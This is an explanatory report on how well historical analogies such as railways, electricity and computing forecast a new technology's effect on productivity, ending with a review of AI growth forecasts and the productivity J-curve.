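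Investors in the 1840s were roughly right about how big the railways would become, but wrong by decades about when. They were forecasting by analogy with the 1830s, when an earlier railway mania had looked like a failure and then paid well. In that decade engineers and promoters had also predicted revenues accurately by counting the traffic already on roads and canals, but the same method failed badly in the 1840s. By 1845 railways were already earning over 1 per cent of GDP, and another tenfold increase would have taken them above 10 per cent. The precedent came from the same industry in the same country only ten years earlier, but it misled investors because the railways had become too large to repeat that growth.

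The telecoms companies of the late 1990s made a similar mistake about demand. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that Odlyzko was among the first to debunk. At that rate, traffic would grow about 160-fold in two years. The actual rate was closer to doubling every year, which amounts to fourfold growth over the same period. A magazine from the business school NYU Stern reported in 2002 that companies had spent $30 billion laying 90 million miles of fibre-optic cable, most of it unused. Odlyzko puts the cost of the American long-distance networks at around $100 billion.

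The historian Larry Schweikart rejected the comparison with railways in *Wire and Rails* (2001). He argued that government subsidies had paid for most American transcontinental railways, whose builders had no reason to look for customers, while private money had built the internet. This is a fair objection to comparisons with the Union Pacific, but not to Odlyzko's, because private investors paid for nearly all of Britain's railways. Schweikart also quoted a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that only 2.6 per cent of the fibre capacity was in use, but did not accept that the industry had overbuilt.

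*Technobubbles* (Odlyzko, 2005) explained a crash that had already happened, so it doesn't count as a forecast of it, but claims about what would follow can be checked. In October 2003, the investor William Janeway argued in *The Spectator* that the dotcom bubble had laid the foundation for prosperity, as railway and canal bubbles had (Janeway, 2003). The cables stayed in the ground and traffic grew, as it had on the railways. But American productivity growth slowed about a year after he wrote, so the infrastructure did not bring another boom.

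Even if a network survives, a mania may have been a bad way to build it. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, quotes the financial historian William Quinn, who says that the bubble left Britain with a badly designed railway that still causes problems. Miller (2003), in *railway.com*, disagreed, noting that by 1870 Britain had more line per square kilometre than France, where the state planned the system, and that British taxpayers had paid nothing. Both can be right, because rival lines between the same towns make a network denser but also waste money.

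Robert Miller, a financial journalist, also used the railways to forecast profits. He thought competition would cut the high earnings of the companies that first built the internet, and that consumers would get most of the benefit. This described the firms that laid the cables well, but not the firms whose services ran over them. DeLong and Summers had told the same 2001 conference as Rivlin that high fixed costs, almost free copies and network effects would let a few large firms dominate a growing share of the economy. By 2025 Krugman was describing the leading technology companies as entrenched quasi-monopolies. A new social network has little to offer people until their friends join, so it can't attract users as easily as a rival railway could win passengers by opening a second line between the same two towns.

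## How often did a technology hailed as the next electricity fail to become one?

Five well-known candidates have so far failed to match electricity. Before anyone could know the outcome, officials, scientists, economists and companies promoted nuclear power, nanotechnology, blockchain, 3D printing and 5G mobile networks as technologies that would transform the economy. Nuclear power clearly fell short, and nanotechnology, blockchain and 3D printing have had much narrower effects than their promoters expected. 5G is too young to judge. There is no exact failure rate because nobody has kept a full list of such candidates, but a rough count suggests that two-thirds or more fail.

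### A list of winners

Steam, electricity, the computer and the internet are the usual comparisons because they succeeded. DeSantis (2024) points out in *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?* that most research on general-purpose technologies looks back at cases like these. These cases can show a forecaster what happens when a technology transforms an economy, but not how likely a new technology is to do so.

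Leaving failed technologies out of these comparisons weakens arguments for patience the most. Weak productivity growth is normal in the early years of a technology that later succeeds, but it is also normal for one that fails, and in failures it never improves. A defender of blockchain today can cite the dynamo's slow payoff as easily as a defender of the computer could in 1990.

The list also depends on who compiles it. Graham and Iacopetta (2008), in *Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology*, complain that economists have favoured energy sources and transport and overlooked materials. They make a good case for steel. Its price fell from £700 a ton in 1815 to about £7 by 1860, and output in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium rose from 125,000 tons in 1861 to 32 million in 1913. Economists have therefore left out some successes as well as failures, though they seldom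 propose adding a failure.

### Five candidates

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter", longer lives and an end to great famines. Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion, on which the commission had a secret research programme. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. When reporters asked Strauss a few days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he said it might be "close at hand". A year later he described fusion as a very long-range prospect.

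Economists had already published a reason for doubt. *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949) identified capital charges, rather than uranium or thorium, as the significant part of the cost of atomic power. It summarised research by the Cowles Commission, an economics institute in Chicago, on possible uses of atomic energy in individual industries, from aluminium and cement to railways and home heating. The institute's full study, *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* by Marschak and Schurr (1950), also covered the oil, coal and electricity industries.

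After the speech, the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a power company, called the slogan a myth because fuel was such a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel makes up a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel lowers the bill by only a fifth, and the customer still needs a meter.

Nuclear plants now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Even much cheaper reactors would mainly have changed how power stations make electricity, not what factories and households can do with it. They would have extended an existing general-purpose technology rather than created a new one. Strauss also wasn't speaking for the experts. He told his audience that the predictions were his own, and James Ramey, a former member of the commission, later said, "Nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously."

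Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at scales of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), had more support from researchers. Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation predicted in 2004 and 2005 that its benefits would equal those of information technology or biotechnology. Whether he was right depends on what counts as nanotechnology. Graham and Iacopetta include the shrinking of computer chips below 100 nanometres, and by that definition nanotechnology is in every phone. But growth accountants already credit those gains to computing. Apart from chips, nanotechnology has produced useful coatings, catalysts, drugs and instruments, but their impact has been much smaller than that of computing.

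In his 2013 State of the Union address, President Barack Obama said that 3D printing, which builds objects in layers from a digital design, could revolutionise how people make almost everything. Manufacturers of custom hearing aids now print most of their shells, and aircraft and medical firms print some parts, but factories still mould, cast or machine most goods.

Blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep consistent without a central owner. Cryptocurrencies remain its main use. In 2022 the Australian Securities Exchange halted a long-delayed project to settle share trades on a blockchain and wrote off most of what it had spent.

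In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) list academic papers from 2018 and 2019 that treated nanotechnology, 3D printing and blockchain as general-purpose technologies or likely ones. They object that such claims generally rest on widespread interest in a technology and neglect how much it can improve and what inventions it prompts in other industries.

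It is not yet clear whether 5G will become the next electricity. The mobile industry marketed it as transformational rather than as a faster version of 4G. In *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) studied earlier technologies, including railways, electricity and computers, to see what they implied for 5G. They warn that the order of events in those histories does not establish what caused what, and need not recur with 5G.

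They also suggest asking which limit on the economy a technology removes. Steam removed the limits of muscle and water power, but it is harder to name a comparable limit that 5G removes for most firms. They warn that a new generation of a technology may arrive before firms have invented uses for the last. Operators in most rich countries have built 5G networks since 2019, but customers mostly use them for what they did on 4G, and engineers are already working on 6G.

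These five cases make failure look more common than it is, because disappointments are easy to remember. A fairer sample is the six technologies that Goldfarb and colleagues say researchers had already labelled general-purpose: machine learning, cloud computing, blockchain, nanotechnology, 3D printing and the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the network). On their evidence up to 2019, machine learning was a likely success, cloud computing was possible and the other four were unlikely. That gives a success rate of between one in six and one in three, but the sample is tiny and the verdicts depend on how reliable the method is.

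### Patents as an early signal

Several economists have tried to recognise general-purpose technologies from patents. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so later citations give some idea of how far an invention's influence spread. The usual measure is the generality index:

$$G=1-\sum_j s_j^2$$

Here *s_j* is the share of a patent's later citations that come from technical field *j*. If four later patents cite an invention, *G* is 0 when all four belong to one field and 0.75 when each belongs to a different field.

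In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied measures of this kind to electricity and concluded that it was not a general-purpose technology. Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007) describe the study in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology*. Moser and Nicholas sorted American patents from the 1920s into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, and looked at how patents from 1976 to 2002 cited them. The electrical patents were broader in scope and more original, in that they cited fewer earlier patents. But later inventors cited them less often, in fewer industries and for a shorter time. Moser and Nicholas concluded that chemicals fitted the description of a general-purpose technology at least as well.

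Kander and colleagues reply that inventors stop citing an idea once it becomes common knowledge. Nobody who patents a washing machine today cites an electrical patent from the 1880s. They also object that Moser and Nicholas counted as electrical only inventions from the industry that produced electricity. By that count, two of the ten most general patents were electrical, but two more used electricity for power.

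They then tested electricity's economic effect directly, using Swedish data from 1915 to 1987. In machinery and chemicals, electricity use and output per unit of energy moved together over the long run. Part of this could be an accounting effect, because when a factory buys electricity, the energy lost in generating it isn't counted in the factory's own energy use. So they recalculated each industry's energy use as if it had burned the fuel to make its own electricity, and still found gains from electrification. This is better evidence of what electricity did for industry than citations are, though it covers energy productivity rather than total factor productivity. The test also needs decades of data, so a forecaster can't use it on a new technology.

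Petralia (2018) reviewed the patent tests and thought that either no technology meets the theoretical criteria or the measures are the wrong way to find one. Most economists would choose the second explanation, because they are much surer that electricity meets the criteria than that citation counts are a good measure. If so, they should also give citation counts little weight when a new technology scores well on them.

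A 2008 study by Jan Youtie and others found nanotechnology patents about as general as those in information technology. Graham and Iacopetta, using American patents from 1975 to 2006 and three definitions of a nanotechnology patent, found them significantly more general. They also calculated what share of the new patents in each of 424 classes cited nanotechnology, and compared the pattern with those for information technology and the combustion engine. They chose the combustion engine as an example of a technology tied to one industry, but that choice is open to dispute, since Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson group it with electricity.

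Patent growth was no better a guide. Nanotechnology patents grew by 17 per cent a year and software patents by 15 per cent, compared with under 3 per cent for combustion engines. Anyone looking at those rates would have expected at least as much from nanotechnology as from software.

Citations also take about ten years to accumulate, and patents record what people invent rather than what firms adopt. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), who pioneered many of these measures, found them promising but said they contradicted one another and had no obvious way to be combined.

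### Job advertisements

Goldfarb and colleagues tried job advertisements instead, reasoning that firms look for skilled staff well before patents appear. They used 202 million American advertisements posted online between January 2010 and October 2019. They started from the technologies in the "hype cycle", a yearly chart by the research firm Gartner, and kept the 21 that the advertisements also listed as skills. For each one they calculated four signals:

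- how evenly the jobs were spread across industries
- the number of research jobs
- the share of the jobs that were in research
- how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries

Machine learning ranked at or near the top on all four signals. It had the most research jobs in 2019, and they were the most evenly spread across industries. Data science, data mining and other related skills often appeared in the same advertisements, so the authors treat the whole cluster as the candidate. Telecommunications, cloud computing and robotics did well on three signals, but research made up less than a tenth of their jobs. Blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology looked unlikely to qualify in their current form.

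The method has one advantage over earlier attempts, because its signals helped predict how many patents a technology would receive five years later, even after allowing for its current patents. But predicting patents is not the same as predicting economic impact. The authors stress that they could only rank technologies against one another, since they had no data on an established general-purpose technology at the same early stage and no threshold for success. Since 2019, machine learning has spread much further and the three technologies they doubted have stayed narrow. This is encouraging, but it is only a handful of correct predictions.

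Timing is a bigger weakness. The same calculation for 2010 would not have picked out machine learning, because few firms outside a small group of industries were hiring for it yet. Its commercial promise became clear only in 2012, when a program based on deep learning, a technique that trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, did unusually well in an image-recognition contest. Quantum computing ranked near the bottom in 2019, but the authors caution that it may have been too early to tell.

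### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine a success rate with an early signal. Suppose one labelled candidate in five succeeds, and 80 per cent of future successes pass an early test, as do 30 per cent of future failures. All three figures are assumptions. The success rate is within the rough range of one in six to one in three, but nobody has measured the other two.

Out of 100 candidates, 20 will succeed and 16 of those will pass the test. The other 80 will fail, and 24 of those will pass as well. So 40 candidates pass, of which 16 succeed, and a candidate that passes has a 40 per cent chance. In general, if *p* is the success rate, *a* the share of successes that pass and *b* the share of failures that pass,

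$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

The table keeps *a* at 80 per cent and varies the other two assumptions.

| Assumed success rate | Weak test: 60% of failures pass | Moderate test: 30% pass | Strong test: 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13% | 23% | 47% |
| 1 in 5 | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| 1 in 3 | 40% | 57% | 80% |

The patent tests are probably weak predictors at best, since nanotechnology did well on them and electricity failed. The test based on job advertisements may be better, but nobody can say by how much until more of its 21 technologies have succeeded or failed.

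These odds make a large difference to a growth forecast. Suppose a successful technology would add one percentage point a year to productivity growth at its peak, close to Crafts's original estimate for electricity. A candidate with a 40 per cent chance of success then has an expected contribution of 0.4 points. A forecaster who copies electricity's full effect is assuming that success is certain.

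A second test helps only if it adds new information. Two independent tests of moderate strength would raise the chance from one in five to 64 per cent. Patents and job advertisements are unlikely to be independent, because a burst of enthusiasm leads firms to hire researchers and file patents. If enthusiasm explains most of the agreement between them, the chance stays much closer to the 40 per cent that one test gives.

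Failing an early test may be even weaker evidence than passing one. Under the original assumptions, a candidate that fails has only a 7 per cent chance of success. But machine learning would have failed in 2010, so suppose that only 40 per cent of eventual successes pass that early. Then 12 of the 20 eventual successes fail the test, as do 56 of the 80 eventual failures. A candidate that fails therefore still has an 18 per cent chance of success, slightly below the 20 per cent it started with.

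## How accurate is forecasting by analogy in general?

Forecasts by analogy have done better than unaided guesses, but they are often badly wrong. When experts used analogies systematically to predict the outcomes of conflicts, fewer than half of their forecasts were right. When researchers used older products to predict the sales of new ones, the typical error was about half of a product's average annual sales. Nobody has run a similar experiment on productivity growth, because too few major technologies have had their full effect.

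### Testing analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight conflicts. Experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Others followed a fixed procedure in which they listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched the outcomes of those cases to the possible outcomes of the conflict. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers, and these were right 46 per cent of the time. Experts who worked together were no more accurate.

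Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That may be because using two analogies improves a forecast, or because people who can think of two know more about the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Unaided experts were no more accurate when they were confident. INFORMS, the American society for operations research, reports in its summary *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* that 28 per cent of their 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, against 41 per cent of their 35 low-confidence forecasts. With so few forecasts, the gap could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to trust confident forecasters more.

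Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested analogies on a problem closer to the spread of a technology. They used the Bass model, a standard description of how a product finds its buyers:

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=\left(p+q\,\frac{Y}{m}\right)(m-Y)$$

Here *Y* is the number of people who have bought the product so far and *m* is the number who eventually will. The coefficient *p* measures how readily people buy regardless of what others do, and *q* measures how strongly they imitate earlier buyers. A new product has no sales history from which to estimate *p* and *q*, so forecasters use the values from older products.

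The researchers estimated these values for 23 consumer electronics products launched in the United States before 1995, such as the fax machine and the camcorder. They then used the estimates to forecast sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras and smartphones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of each product's mean annual sales.

| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error |
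|---|---|
| Averages from two published lists | 103 and 69 per cent |
| One older product chosen at random | 69 per cent |
| The most similar older product | 65 per cent |
| The three most similar | 59 per cent |
| The five most similar | 53 per cent |
| All 23 older products | 53 per cent |
| The best single product, chosen with hindsight | 30 per cent |

Using several analogies clearly helped, though going beyond five or six added little. Choosing them carefully helped much less. The researchers scored similarity on 13 characteristics, such as whether a product was portable and how many days an average earner would have to work to buy it, but using the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Even a forecaster who knew which single product would work best would have been off by 30 per cent.

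These errors are also lower than a real forecaster's would be, because the researchers took the eventual size of each market, *m*, from the sales that later occurred. A real forecaster would have to predict *m* too, just as someone forecasting productivity growth has to predict the size of the gain.

Part of the problem was that the later products spread faster. A regression that predicted *q* from the characteristics of the older products underestimated it by 0.26 on average. In the Bass model, sales peak ln(*q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*) years after launch. If *p* is 0.02, a forecast *q* of 0.40 puts the peak at about seven years, while a true value of 0.66 puts it at about five. The researchers therefore suggest using recent products as analogies, or adjusting the older ones for the trend.

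Both experiments favour using several analogies, but some forecasters compared the computer only with the dynamo. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to rate how similar each analogy is to the case being forecast. Rating similarity was part of the procedure that raised accuracy in the conflict experiment, but nobody tested its effect separately, and it improved the sales forecasts only slightly. It may still be worth rating similarity before looking at the outcomes, because that makes it harder to pick the analogy that gives the answer one wants.

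### Checking old forecasts

Several researchers have checked old technology forecasts against what happened. Most of these forecasts did not rely on analogies, but the results give some idea of how well people predict technology decades ahead.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate, but events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen at some point. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so forecast dates can't be corrected by moving them all earlier or later.

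A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the time horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. The popular forecast based on the dynamo would have failed too. If someone in 1990 had used it to predict a computer boom in 2005, the boom would have had to start between mid-2000 and mid-2009 for the forecast to pass.

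*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extended the method to economics, population, energy and other subjects. Of 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, 35 per cent succeeded. The success rate was 37 per cent for technology but 18 per cent for the economy, the lowest of the six subjects. That is a bad sign for forecasts of a technology's effect on growth, which require getting both the technology and the economy right.

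Mullins also found that 48 per cent of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, against 16 per cent of those based on expert opinion. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one study published in 1964 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and half of the trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly. The success rate stayed between 33 and 36 per cent across forecast horizons, but a forecast made 30 years ahead could be nine years out and still count as a success.

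Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found much higher accuracy. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the accuracy of 81 predictions for 2020, drawn from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, scored 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65.

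Most of the difference from the other reviews probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as right if, by 2020, any country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. By that standard nanotechnology, blockchain and 3D printing were all successes. It is much easier to predict whether a technology will exist than how much it will add to productivity, and a good record on the first kind of prediction is little evidence of accuracy on the second.

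Measured accuracy also depends on who scores the forecasts. Krugman thought about a third of the hundred innovations on Kahn's 1967 list had arrived. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reports that a panel of technologists and futurists rated just under half of them as good and timely. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the book in which Kahn and Anthony Wiener published the list, and judged 12 successful.

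Albright's panel rated about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications as correct, far more than in other fields. He suggested that steady improvements in capability and cost were already visible in 1967, so forecasters could extend them. This supports forecasting from a technology's own trend rather than from another technology's history. The computer's own speed of adoption would also have given a better date for the computer boom than electricity's timetable.

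Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, doubts that such reviews can teach much. He worked for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned Mullins's study. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with. Fye and Mullins both compared success rates with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their versions of a random guess convincing. Without a good baseline, nobody can tell whether a 35 per cent success rate is good, because that depends on how hard the questions were.

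### Reference-class forecasting

The formal alternative to picking an analogy is to collect many similar cases and start from how often each outcome occurred. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business strategy researcher Dan Lovallo set out the reasoning in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), contrasting the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case at hand, with the outside view, which looks at the record of similar cases.

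Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members, one of whom was an expert on curricula, all expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When somebody asked about other teams, the expert recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned this into a procedure for planners:

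1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Work out the distribution of their results.
3. Place the new project in that distribution, and adjust only for good reasons.

His 2004 guidance for the British Department for Transport drew on dozens of railway projects. It advised planners to add 40 per cent to a railway's estimated cost if they would accept a 50 per cent risk of overspending, and 57 per cent if they would accept only a 20 per cent risk.

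Railway budgets suit this method because there are many of them, they all measure the same thing, and the records include the failures. General-purpose technologies suit it poorly because there are few of them, economists date and measure their effects differently, and the usual list contains only successes. Forecasters can also disagree about which class to use. They could compare computers with other general-purpose technologies, other networks or other kinds of office equipment, and each class would give a different answer.

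Even so, base rates are hard to beat. In the political scientist Philip Tetlock's early forecasting tournaments, experts struggled to do better than simple extrapolation when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023). Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is only modest evidence that expertise can help over long periods.

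### What four cases can support

Suppose that a new technology's productivity lag comes from the same population as the lags of *n* earlier technologies. If all *n* + 1 lags are put in order, the new one is equally likely to take any place. It therefore has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of being the shortest and the same chance of being the longest, so

$$P(\text{new lag falls outside the past range})=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

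With four past cases (steam, electricity, computing and the internet), the chance that a new technology's lag falls outside the range of the earlier lags is 40 per cent. With three cases it is 50 per cent, and with 19 it is 10 per cent. The formula doesn't show how far outside the range the new lag might fall.

The range depends on the start dates. The four technologies' lags run from 26 to 81 years when measured from the earlier arrival dates, and from 4 to 25 years when measured from the later ones. The two ranges do not overlap, and each would still miss 40 per cent of the time.

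The four cases are also not independent. The internet runs on computers, and its productivity surge is the same one that economists credit to computing, so the two lags end in the same year. Counting them as one case leaves three, which raises the chance of a miss to 50 per cent. Computers also need electricity, and power stations have generated much of it with steam turbines. Electricity and computing both had their surges in the United States, so these cases may reflect its large home market, laws and labour force more than the technologies themselves.

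The assumption that the new technology comes from the same population is doubtful too. If lags are getting shorter, as they are on some choices of dates, the next one is more likely to fall below the range than above it. The calculation also assumes that the new technology will succeed. If its chance of success is 40 per cent, as in the earlier worked example, the chance of a productivity surge at a lag within the range of the four earlier lags is only 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent.

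The same reasoning applies to size, which Crafts gives only for steam, electricity and computing. Even if the next general-purpose technology belongs with these three, it has a one in four chance of adding less than steam, the smallest contributor, and the same chance of adding more than computing, the largest.

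## What have these comparisons forecast for AI since 2016, and how do the forecasts stand?

Forecasters who compare AI with electricity or computers have mostly expected it to add 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for about a decade. Several of these forecasts have no end date, and the rest have not reached theirs. American output per hour has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent over the previous twelve years. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of this increase came before generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code, had spread.

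### The forecasts

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that AI was a general-purpose technology and that weak productivity growth was normal in the early years of such technologies. They gave no overall figure or date for AI's effect, but they worked through two examples. Cutting the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years would add 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Replacing 60 per cent of the country's 2.2 million call-centre workers would add about 0.1 percentage points a year. Nine years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but people still drive most lorries, buses and taxis.

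The consultancy McKinsey forecast in *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018) that AI would raise world output by about 16 per cent by 2030, adding 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. The figure came from a simulation, and McKinsey used history mainly for comparison. It credited steam with adding 0.3 points to annual productivity growth, industrial robots with 0.4 and information technology with 0.6. It assumed that adoption of AI would follow an S-shaped curve, so most of the gain would come late in the period.

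Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years, once most firms were using it. This adds up to about 15 per cent over the decade, the figure given in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). They based the estimate on the share of work that AI could take over, then checked it against the productivity booms that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. By their account, both booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology, and raised growth by about 1.5 points a year for ten years.

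Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel relied on history most directly, in *AI and Growth* (2024). They calculated that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade if it follows the electricity boom of the 1920s, or 0.8 if it follows the digital boom of the late 1990s.

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, predicted that AI would take decades to have a noticeable effect on GDP growth or on how many people work. He made the prediction in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, where GPT means general-purpose technology. Firms had to reorganise before steam, electricity and personal computers had such effects, and he thought he could expect the same of AI without following its technical details.

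Two well-known forecasts make no use of earlier technologies. The accountancy firm PwC used a model of the world economy in *Sizing the Prize* (2017) to estimate that AI could raise world GDP by up to 14 per cent in 2030. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks and cut their costs by about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in TFP of 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

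| Forecast | Size | Horizon | How it uses history |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 | World GDP up to 14 per cent higher | 2030 | Not at all |
| Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2017 | None given | None given | Copies the delay before earlier booms |
| McKinsey, 2018 | World GDP 16 per cent higher, or 1.2 points a year | 2030 | Compares its result with steam, robots and computing |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Just under 1.5 points a year, United States | Ten years after wide adoption | Checks size and timing against motors and personal computers |
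| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | 2024–34 | Copies the size of two earlier booms |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | About 0.07 points a year of TFP | 2024–34 | Not at all |
| Hanson, about 2025 | Large in the end | Decades | Copies the delay |

Goldman's forecast from history that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth is too high for a single technology. American productivity growth rose by about 1.4 points after 1995, but information technology accounted for only about 0.8 of them. Estimates of electricity's contribution at its peak range from about 0.6 to 1 point. Goldman is therefore expecting AI alone to match the combined effect of everything that raised growth in those decades. Aghion and Bunel's lower figure is closer to what computing contributed.

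McKinsey's comparison has the opposite fault. It makes AI look twice as powerful as information technology, at 1.2 points against 0.6. But in the United States, where the gains were largest, computing contributed about 1.5 points a year at its peak. McKinsey's forecast is for the whole world, so it isn't directly comparable with either the 0.6 or the 1.5.

Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.8 to 1.3 is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only two cases. If AI's effect is drawn from the same population as those two, it has a two in three chance of falling outside the range. They also redid Acemoglu's calculation with their own reading of the evidence on tasks and got anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68, so building a forecast from tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty. Acemoglu's figure depends on early studies of AI systems much weaker than today's,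 and it leaves out gains from faster research.

Goldman based both the ten-year horizon and the size of its forecast on the booms of the 1920s and 1995–2004, which each lasted about ten years. After 2000, economists most often went wrong in forecasting how long a boom would last.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also proposed a mechanism, now known as the productivity J-curve, to explain why statistics might understate a technology's benefits at first and overstate them later. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time redesigning jobs, cleaning up data and learning new methods. The national accounts count those hours but mostly do not count what they produce, because a better way of working isn't a product that anyone sells. Measured productivity therefore falls or grows slowly. Later the new methods raise sales, and measured productivity rises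 too much because the accounts left out most of the earlier investment that made the gains possible.

In a hypothetical economy, people work 100 hours a year and produce one unit of output an hour. Firms spend 3 hours on redesign in year 2, 5 in year 3 and 2 in year 4, then stop. Each hour of redesign adds 0.4 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Hours on redesign | Recorded output | Output including the new methods | Recorded growth | True growth |
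|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 97 | 100 | −3.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 96.2 | 101.2 | −0.8% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 101.2 | 103.2 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 104 | 104 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

Recorded growth is too low for two years and too high for the next two. By year 5 the two measures agree, so the J-curve delays the gain in the statistics but doesn't change its final size. The recorded boom in years 4 and 5 is therefore a poor guide to later growth.

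For TFP, the three economists derived the error as

$$\text{measured TFP growth}-\text{true TFP growth}=\frac{rK}{Y}\,g_K-\frac{zI}{Y}\,g_I$$

Here *K* is the stock of uncounted assets, such as new methods and trained staff, *r* is what a unit of it earns in a year, *I* is new investment in those assets and *z* is the price of that investment. *Y* is output and each *g* is a growth rate. The term with *I* is larger while firms rapidly increase this investment, so measured growth is too low. Once investment levels off, the term with *K* is larger and measured growth is too high.

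The error in their own illustration is small. Uncounted investment rises to about 0.6 per cent of output after five years and then fades. When their numbers are put into the formula, measured TFP growth is too low by less than 0.1 percentage points a year at worst, and too high by about 0.3 points in year 7. The error grows in proportion to the investment, so the J-curve can hide a large gain only if firms are investing very heavily in things that statisticians do not count.

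Uncounted investment must *rise* by about 1 per cent of GDP every year to hide a full percentage point of annual growth. After five years, American firms would be spending about 5 per cent of GDP on it, or some $1.5 trillion a year. That is a lot, but Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have grounds for expecting large sums. Firms that install company-wide planning software usually spend several times as much on redesign and training as on the hardware and software. Each dollar of computer capital was also associated with about ten dollars of stock-market value, which they interpret as a sign of hidden assets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since successful firms may simply buy more computers.

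Their smaller example, from AI, was self-driving cars, where about $80 billion of investment between 2014 and 2017 had produced hardly any sales. They estimated that this had lowered measured productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

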